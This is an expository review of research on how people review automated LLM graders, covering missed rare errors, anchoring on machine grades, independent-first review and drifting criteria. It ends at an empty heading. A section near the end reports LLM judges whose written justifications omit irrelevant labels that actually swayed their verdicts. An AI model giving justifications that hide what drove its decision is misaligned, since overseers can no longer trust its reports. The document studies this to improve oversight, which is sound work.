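### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who checks a good grader's work is looking for rare errors. Psychologists have studied searches for rare targets mostly with images, asking people to find a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect called the low-prevalence effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of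 the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% of the same cancers when the set of images contained many.

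People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of harmless items they report, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If a reviewer catches 90% of wrong grades and flags 10% of correct ones, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If errors become rare and c rises to 0.8 while d′ stays the same, the reviewer catches only 68% of wrong grades and flags 2% of correct ones.

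*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with targets on 1% to 30% of trials and searches with targets on 40% to 60%. Searchers were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rarer. Their criterion for reporting one rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), with no reliable change in their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

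Attention lapses may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The slips Fleck and Mitroff described would call for a different remedy. A button to go back lets people correct an answer they know is wrong, but it doesn't help someone who never noticed the target.

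### Why people widen a category when its examples become scarce

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they judged innocuous ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

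In grading, this effect could hide progress. Suppose a new model gives half as many seriously harmful answers as the old one. If reviewers start failing milder answers that they used to pass, the reported failure rate may hardly move. The researchers point out, in a passage quoted by Big Think, that widening a category isn't always a mistake. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who sees little violence shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault. A rubric for comparing models over time needs a fixed standard, like the officer's.

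Feedback helps determine whether people miss rare targets or widen the category. In the categorisation experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people told after each item whether they were right reported too few targets, while people without feedback widened the category. In their pooled data on visual search, feedback after every item increased the shift towards missing targets by 0.97 standard deviations, although the confidence interval (0.08 to 1.86) is wide. In more realistic searches, for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the tendency to miss rare targets but didn't reliably lead people to widen the category.

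None of these experiments used AI outputs, but some features of visual screening carry over to transcript review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older vigilance studies. A transcript also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. But a visual searcher usually knows what the target looks like, whereas a transcript reviewer may have to work out what an error would be.

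Reviewers also seldom learn whether a verdict was right. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate how many rare errors reviewers miss, and it becomes more plausible that reviewers widen what they count as an error. This is most likely with loose criteria such as harmfulness, and least likely when the reviewer checks for a stated fact. Reviewers can also miss errors that are common. In the programming study, four of the six tasks contained a defect, and people still missed most of the silent ones.

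### How well the remedies work

Airport software already plants images of weapons in X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards, mainly for training and to monitor performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 displays with planted targets, followed by feedback, increased the share of real targets they found without increasing false alarms.

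The second experiment showed a limit to this method. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. Detection improved more for kinds planted more often, and not at all for a kind that was never planted. In a third experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the target planted most often, but didn't inspect more items.

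For grading, this suggests that planted errors will mainly help reviewers find similar errors. Planting only wrong figures may not help them notice missing warnings. The eye tracking gives little support to the hope that planted errors make people check everything for longer, but the students weren't paid for each target they found, whereas reviewers would be under Yin and colleagues' proposal. Planted targets were also common, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25% in the first experiment.

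Other results on planted cases are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments in which only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. Even when planted errors don't improve checking, they let an evaluator estimate how many errors of that kind each reviewer misses.

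Attention checks, such as an item with an obvious answer, catch people who aren't reading, but people who pass them still give inconsistent ratings on other items. Screening people by background is no better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Li describes a stronger check from survey research, which repeats a question in reversed form to see whether the two answers are consistent.

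Spending little time on a task and reporting a less thorough check may also be warning signs. In the laboratory study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time went on the repair. They also rated their own checking as more thorough when they fixed the defect (4.14 out of 5, against 3.49). Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how confident they are, as long as the evaluator compares each reviewer's answers with their usual ones.

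There is less evidence for smaller batches. The interviewed developers gave agents small tasks partly because the results were easier to review, but nobody compared this with reviewing larger pieces. Becker and colleagues recount that in visual search, showing half of a display at a time didn't reduce the low-prevalence effect, and neither did real-time feedback on which areas people had not yet looked at. Shorter sessions may still relieve fatigue, which is a separate problem. Asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, did eliminate the effect, but it returned when researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target. Asking a reviewer to point to the weakest step in a transcript might direct their attention usefully, but they could still judge that step too leniently.

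Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey changes the distribution of answers dramatically, which suggests that many people had been answering without having a view. But in Krosnick's account, "don't know" is itself a way to avoid thinking. An evaluator can make the option less attractive by requiring a reason or by defining when it applies, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend for "maybe".

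Some evidence supports paying reviewers more for catching rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. A bonus for every flag would encourage false alarms unless someone verified the flags. Money is unlikely to stop reviewers from widening their definition of an error, since Levari and colleagues paid people to keep their standard constant and they still failed to do so. An evaluator can at least detect the drift by mixing previously graded outputs into the queue and checking whether they still receive the same grades.

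## What happens when reviewers see the machine's grade first

A reviewer working with an automated grader may see the machine's grade from the start and confirm or edit it. In independent-first review, the reviewer instead grades the output alone and records a verdict before seeing the machine's grade, if they see it at all.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, tried showing assessors the machine's grade first in 2024. According to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), some assessors received text passages sorted by the relevance grade an LLM had given each passage. The organisers told the assessors which grade each group had, and the assessors edited the grades they disagreed with.

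The main risk of showing reviewers the machine's grade first is anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. When people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to be closer to that number, even if it is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarises one proposed mechanism, in which people start from the number they see and adjust away from it, but not far enough. For example, a reviewer who would have given an essay 8 out of 10 might see the machine's 5, find reasons to raise it and settle on 6 or 7.

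*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme failure, the rubber-stamp effect, in which reviewers trust an LLM's labels and approve them without checking them critically. It argues that fatigue and repetition make this more likely. Records of rubber-stamping show almost no changes, whereas an anchored reviewer may change many grades and still leave them too close to the machine's.

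### Labels that move towards the model's

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change people's labels. Their experiment at MIT involved 410 crowdworkers and over 7,000 annotations. The crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations, not AI outputs, but evaluators collect reference labels in much the same way.

In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Employers" or "Not wanting to get the virus", and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a list of suggested tags, one as the same list marked as coming from AI, and one with the labels already highlighted in the answer form.

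The crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions were shown. When all five people had to agree on a label, the overlap rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with the highlighted version. Agreement among five people who have seen the same suggestion is weaker evidence of reliable labels than agreement among five who graded independently.

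GPT-4's suggested labels did not save time. People took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the difference. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels to score GPT-4. Their measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

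F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision here is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference labels. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the reference labels that the model found. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

GPT-4's labels, which were the same in both comparisons, had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as a list. On one label, "Health Education & Support", F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

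Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotes, unassisted people apply it to 10, and five quotes are on both lists. Precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.33. Other people then see the model's suggestions before applying the label to 18 quotes, 16 of which are on the model's list. Precision is now 80%, recall is 89% and F1 is 0.84. The model appears far more accurate, although only the people's answers have changed. The evaluation is circular because the reference labels, which should be independent of the model, come partly from it.

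The assisted labels may still have been better. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone probably overlooked some that applied, and the experiment had no expert answers to show which set was more accurate. But even if the suggestions helped overall, the assisted labels would be a poor test of GPT-4, because any wrong suggestion that a person accepted would be counted as correct. Taking the suggestions from one model and testing another may not solve this, because GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed more with each other (an average F1 of 0.62) than either model's did with those of unassisted people.

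Anchoring can also change an evaluation's results. The crowd applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotes without help and to 19 with GPT-4's list. If reviewers saw an automated judge's labels before sorting an agent's failures by cause, and the judge assigned one cause too often, that cause could look several times as common as it is.

The participants were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and the models are now old. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less swayed by the suggestions.

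### Wrong marks from a colleague or an AI

To find out whether a suggestion misleads people, researchers need to know the correct answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and a fair mark was 8; in the lenient version, one was correct and a fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI grader and asked the teachers for their own mark.

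The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. The original mark was always three points away.

| Original mark | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh marks, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger with the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) in a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

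The evidence supports a narrower claim than *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the headline used by Monash University, where one of the researchers works. The AI label mattered only when the mark was too harsh, and the teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, including on ability and fairness. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, with the answer key in view.

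The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader seem competent, and they attribute most of the effect to perceived ability. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been partly justifying a decision they had already made.

Teachers left larger errors in the lenient version than in the harsh one, whichever label they saw. Their marks were on average well over a point from the fair one in every condition, even though the answers were already marked right or wrong. The results therefore don't show that people correct lenient machine grades well. Anchoring is a likely cause of the errors, but no group graded the exercise without seeing a grade of 5, so the experiment can't show how much of the error anchoring explains.

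### Judging before or after the machine

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge differently when they see an AI's answer first. In the first experiment, 150 people rated the probability of guilt in three fictional criminal cases as high, medium or low, using witness testimony and help from a supposed AI system. The system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the system's answer. The others saw its answer first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement.

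*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar comparison with trainee teachers in China. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, two groups of 80 chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI's recommendation matched an expert panel's answer in six scenarios and contained a plausible error in the other six. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched the experts'.

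| Percentage correct | Judged first | Saw the machine's answer first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agudo: own judgement, machine wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Agudo: confirming or changing the machine's wrong answer | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Yan: final answer, machine wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Yan: final answer, machine right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

In both experiments, people who judged first gave far more correct answers when the machine was wrong. But in Agudo's experiment, most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the machine's answer, and the remaining difference (43.2% against 34.2%) was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, gave much the same result. Judging first therefore helps most reliably if the evaluator keeps the first verdict instead of overwriting it with the reviewer's later decision.

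In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people chose the same wrong rating as the system. Another 67 chose "medium", which was neither the system's answer nor the one the testimony supported. Counting only the people who copied the system's rating would have missed most of its influence.

In Yan's experiment, participants who judged first kept more of their advantage after seeing the advice. They copied all of a wrong recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the recommendation first. More of the advantage may have lasted because participants chose between distinct plans and reasons, with no "medium" option as a compromise. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

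Both studies have limits as evidence about grading. Agudo and colleagues used members of the public and a fictional court system. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and half the recommendations were wrong, a higher error rate than most evaluators would accept in a grader. Judging first also meant writing down an answer, which may have made people feel committed to it, so the benefit may not come from the order alone.

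Hiding the machine's grade may not remove its influence on a reviewer who has worked with the same machine before. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of fictional tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. These people made more errors than those who worked without the AI, and some of the bias remained after the help was removed. Warnings reduced the problem but did not remove it, and saying that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than saying it was right 80% of the time. An evaluator who wants independent labels should therefore prefer reviewers who have not recently checked the same machine's grades.

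### When human changes make a score worse

Anchored reviewers change wrong grades too little, but reviewers can also change grades they should leave alone. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the chosen recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

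Letting people adjust the algorithm's recommendations raised the share of choices in its favour from 66% to 73%. It also made the predictions slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. People changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't accepting them automatically. But they changed the least accurate quarter less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts.

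This was a prediction task, which is harder to check than most grading. The participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the algorithm used, and they had no information showing which recommendations were far off. Reviewers who read an agent's transcript can often find evidence that the judge overlooked. If they see only the judge's score and a short summary, they are closer to the position of these participants, and their corrections may add more noise than accuracy.

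Experts can also give a machine too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated the AI's findings and their own as independent evidence. Their performance did improve when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. A reviewer therefore contributes most when they know something that the machine does not.

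### When the machine's suggestions help

Machine suggestions can improve grading when they direct graders to evidence and leave the score to them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had 21 professional translators grade English–German translations. Usually a grader reads the translation, marks each error as minor or major and then gives a score from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GPT-4 marked possible errors in advance. The translators could remove, change or add marks, and they gave the score themselves.

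In one study, GPT-4 marked errors in texts before human graders reviewed them. The researchers made it mark too much rather than too little, because removing a false alarm is easier than searching a whole text for a missed error. Graders who saw the marks agreed more with one another and with their own earlier scores. Shared suggestions would raise agreement even if they were wrong, so a better test is whether graders noticed errors that GPT-4 had not marked. The researchers planted such errors, and the assisted graders marked 71% of them, compared with 56% for graders working alone. After encountering a planted error, the assisted graders also accepted fewer of GPT-4's other marks (73%, down from 84%), so they were still paying attention.

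The marks still influenced the scores, which averaged 76.7 with assistance and 81.8 without it. Assisted graders were also less likely to score a damaged translation below its intact version (76% against 86%), even though they marked more of the damage. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that highlighted errors draw attention to a translation's faults. An evaluator shouldn't compare one system's assisted scores with another's unassisted scores, because a five-point difference could come entirely from the grading method.

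Assistance also saved little time per passage, which fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but mainly because the assisted version contained over three times as many marks, most of them supplied by GPT-4.

Showing reviewers a complete verdict may also help if the machine is more careful than they are. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared assessors with GPT-4o on whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. Assessors matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they could see it. Chance agreement, calculated from the label counts, was almost the same in both conditions (34% and 35%), so it doesn't explain the rise. However, the two conditions covered different topics, which may explain some of it.

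Anchoring would produce such a rise, but so would assessors noticing their own mistakes. To investigate the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues had another person carefully regrade 537 randomly sampled items. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both figures are low, but they suggest that at least some of the shift towards GPT-4o's labels was an improvement. Assessors who saw those labels were also less lenient than GPT-4o, choosing "no support" for 31% of items compared with its 19%.

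Whether suggestions help seems to depend mainly on how often they are right and how easily the reviewer can check them. A translator can compare a highlighted phrase with the original, and an assessor can look for a claim in a short passage. The MIT crowdworkers had less to check against, because whether a quote expresses "hope" is partly a matter of interpretation. But a clear answer is not enough on its own, since Agudo's participants were misled even when the testimony clearly supported one verdict.

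The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes dividing the work so that people never have to react to a machine's grade. Experts decide what information a good answer should contain, and an LLM searches the outputs for it. The LLM's matches still need an independent check, since it can miss unusual wording or accept vague wording.

### What independent-first review costs

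The drawback is that someone has to grade each output without help, though this may take little extra time for short outputs. At the speeds Zouhar and colleagues measured, grading 1,000 passages would take about 16 hours without assistance and 14.5 with it. In the MIT experiment, suggestions saved no time.

Withholding the automated judge's grade adds much more reviewer time when outputs are long and the judge can point to a specific problem. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read an agent's transcript but two minutes to check one step the judge has flagged, reading 1,000 transcripts would take 500 hours, while checking one flagged step in each would take about 33. But a reviewer who checks only the flagged step can only confirm or reject the judge's finding, and can't find problems the judge missed elsewhere in the transcript.

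Reviewers who work alone also lose the machine's help when it is right. In Agudo's first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the system's answer before judging were correct on both of the cases it got right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. The difference disappeared in the second experiment. According to the New Hampshire article, people also find it hard to turn a long output and a complex rubric into a single number, and their criteria may shift as they grade. An evaluator can recover some of the machine's help by revealing its grade after the reviewer records a verdict, keeping both, and sending disagreements to a third person. Thakur's results are a reason not to assume that the first reviewer was right.

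In Yan's figures, judging first raised the share of correct final answers by 16.2 percentage points when the machine's advice was wrong and lowered it by one point when the advice was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the machine's recommendations were wrong. The true threshold could be far from 6%, because the estimate of the one-point drop is imprecise. At the unfavourable end of that estimate's confidence interval, the threshold would be roughly 40%.

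Independent-first review is most clearly justified when the human labels will be used to test the automated grader. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three people score a sample of outputs without seeing the LLM judge's scores. The judge's average was 0.33 points above theirs for outputs produced with GPT models but only 0.16 above for those produced with Claude models, so a comparison based on its scores would have favoured GPT. Had the raters seen the judge's scores first, the two gaps might have shrunk without the judge becoming any fairer. Labels anchored to the judge's scores would also lead an evaluator to correct the reported score too little. Testing the grader requires only a sample, which limits the extra work. Independently grading 60 of the 1,000 transcripts in the example above would take 30 hours.

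Independent-first review is harder to justify when the reviewer only has to confirm a fact that takes seconds to check, such as whether a booking exists in a database. It is more worthwhile when a wrong verdict on a single output would have serious consequences. The section after next describes how OpenAI uses it.

An evaluator who lets reviewers edit machine grades can still measure how much those grades influence the reviewers. Dietz and colleagues suggest comparing edited labels with labels made without seeing the machine's grade, which works best if the evaluator assigns outputs to the two methods at random. They also suggest planting wrong labels to see whether reviewers object. This will catch a reviewer who approves everything, but the evaluator also needs to record how far each correction goes. A reviewer who raises a planted 2 to a 5 has noticed the error, but if the output deserved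 an 8, the grade is still three points too low.

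## What reviewers can learn about a grader they cannot see into

Reviewers can check a grader's work more efficiently if they know where it tends to fail. For example, a reviewer who knows that an LLM judge overlooks missing safety warnings can look for those first. Evaluators seldom have a list of a judge's weaknesses to share, so reviewers have to infer them from what they can see.

A reviewer may be unable to see the rubric and prompt, the model and its version, or the reasons for a verdict. Revealing one of these doesn't reveal the others. A company may publish its judge's prompt but run it on a commercial model that the provider can change without notice. Another may use a downloaded model that never changes but keep the rubric secret so that developers can't tailor outputs to it. Even someone who has both the prompt and the model can't tell from them why an answer got a 6 rather than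 a 7.

Code-based graders are easier to inspect, at least when the code is short. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automated checks for an LLM's outputs. Some wanted to read the code for each check and choose the best version themselves. One would read functions of up to about ten lines but judge longer ones by their results. Five found LLM-based checks harder to trust than code-based ones because code was easier to edit.

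### Why a published prompt doesn't make verdicts predictable

A rubric leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. A judge prompted to give a mark out of 10 for accuracy and clarity still has to decide how many marks to deduct for a false sentence and whether clear writing can make up for it. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), LLM judges have implicit biases about which criteria matter most and score criteria inconsistently as a result.

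Different models also apply the same rubric with very different severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs use the same rubric prompt to mark 977 student essays written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the exam's 1,000-point scale. Rewording the rubric barely changed the models' order of severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it considerably on a set of English essays (0.56).

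*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make a judge's scores more consistent across different wordings of the prompt. But a reader still has to see examples of the judge's grading to know how it will grade.

### Learning a grader's weak spots

To learn where a grader goes wrong, a reviewer needs to see it grade varied outputs, have an independent way of knowing the right grade, and find out promptly which grades were wrong. Suppose a grader misses arithmetic errors in tables, and 5% of outputs contain one. A reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing at least one such output in a sample of ten, and a 92% chance in a sample of 50. Even then, the reviewer won't notice that a "pass" is wrong without redoing the sums or getting the right answer from someone else. If the correction arrives weeks later as a change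 in the overall score, the reviewer won't know which outputs caused it.

A reviewer who sees only grades may see many varied cases but lacks the other two conditions. Reviewers may take agreement with the judge as confirmation, even when both have missed the same error. Those who check only the outputs the judge failed never see the ones it wrongly passed.

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested whether people can improve an LLM's labels without reference labels. The task was labelling tweets about COVID-19 rather than grading AI outputs, but it resembles tuning an LLM judge. Twenty people, nearly all graduate students, wrote a prompt telling GPT-4o how to rate each tweet's sentiment on a five-point scale. They looked at the resulting labels, revised the prompt and repeated this at least four times. Half received 10 labelled tweets per round and half received 50, though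 the second group didn't have to check them all. Each person then labelled 50 new tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of that person's prompt against those labels.

After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 55.3%, or about half a tweet out of 50. Participants had plenty of feedback from the model but no measure of whether a revision had helped.

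Accuracy improved for six of the ten people who received 50 tweets per round and for three of the ten who received 10 tweets. This fits the idea that people need to see varied cases, but the evidence is weak. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The second group started with more accurate prompts (56.4% versus 52.0%), which left it less room to improve.

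### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers may also change their own standards as they read, which makes a grader's errors harder to identify. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Practitioners in their study had up to 40 minutes to build checks for the output of an LLM that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the researchers' tool, EvalGen, chose the checks that best matched those grades.

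Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the LLM's outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names. One person twice gave an output a bad grade they no longer believed in, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

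Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a grader made a mistake or the instruction was unclear. All the participants in their study wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One meant that "#Nike" should not count as a name, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character. The check matched the second person's grades but not the first's, however many outputs the first person graded.

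Shankar and colleagues' study had nine participants with one short session each, so it can't show how common criteria drift is or whether it stops. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or they were fitting the criteria to quirks of the sample. This matters when the system under test changes, since criteria fitted to one model's outputs may miss another's faults. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats changing criteria as useful and presents a scoring tool that derives them from the outputs instead of requiring them in advance.

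Standards may also shift between sessions. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea. Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an LLM evaluator to each participant's first-round ratings and used it to pick the ideas for the second round.

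After the tuning, the new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but the score for the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After correcting for this rise, Zhang and colleagues found no gain (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant either, so the paper's title overstates the evidence for a general drift. Individual ratings of the unchanged idea were only moderately repeatable, while the weight people gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same. Including the repeated idea still kept the researchers from reporting an improvement they couldn't support.

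### Whether a judge's reasons expose its errors

Many LLM judges write a justification with each grade, but it may not describe what produced the grade. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached irrelevant labels, such as a supposed author or date, to otherwise unchanged answers. The labels shifted the judges' verdicts, but the justifications rarely mentioned them and typically cited the quality of the content.

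Wrong verdicts don't usually come with visibly faulty reasoning either. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, human annotators found that the reasons supported the verdict about as consistently when it was wrong as when it was right. They flagged reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8% of cases, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions will catch few errors.

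In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind directly tested whether a judge's reasons help people grade. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. Crowdworkers then judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They were split into ten groups of about 70 people. One group worked without the fact-checker, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

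When people saw the quotations along with the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they correctly judged 86% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. But they did significantly worse than people working alone on the sentences it got wrong, which largely cancelled out the gain. Showing people quotations and search results without the reasoning or verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

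A verdict misled people when it came with the reasoning or a confidence score, either of which made it more convincing. The reasoning without a verdict did no significant harm, and neither did a verdict alone. Showing people two opposing arguments also avoided harm, but it gave no benefit.

In a later round, crowdworkers who had practised the task no longer benefited from the quotations, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. An evaluator who tests a display on new reviewers can't assume it will still help them months later.

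Two other experiments tested explanations of an AI's answer, not of a grade. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 19 undergraduates judged whether an LLM's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so the result shows no benefit from seeing the working but doesn't establish harm. The researchers then used LLMs as readers and found that the working from more accurate models was often less helpful for spotting those models' wrong answers.

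*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people judge an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw its explanation answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. People who saw explanations also agreed with correct answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%). Explanations may have helped because LSAT questions contain everything needed to check an argument, whereas checking a claim about the world requires outside evidence.

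The prompt-writing experiment also varied whether people saw GPT-4o's explanations. Accuracy improved for two of the eight people who used them and seven of the twelve who didn't. The comparison was not fully random, because the researchers counted among the twelve two people who had access to the explanations, one who turned them off after the first round and one who never used them. People who used explanations also agreed more with one another in their final labels (an average kappa of 0.33, against 0.19 for those who didn't).

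He and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people more likely to agree with the model. If so, the accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because people wrote their reference labels at the end, after reading the explanations. Those labels may have moved closer to what GPT-4o produced with every prompt, including the first. That could be why the first prompts written by people who used explanations already scored 59.0%, compared with 51.0% for the others.

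### When one judge replaces another

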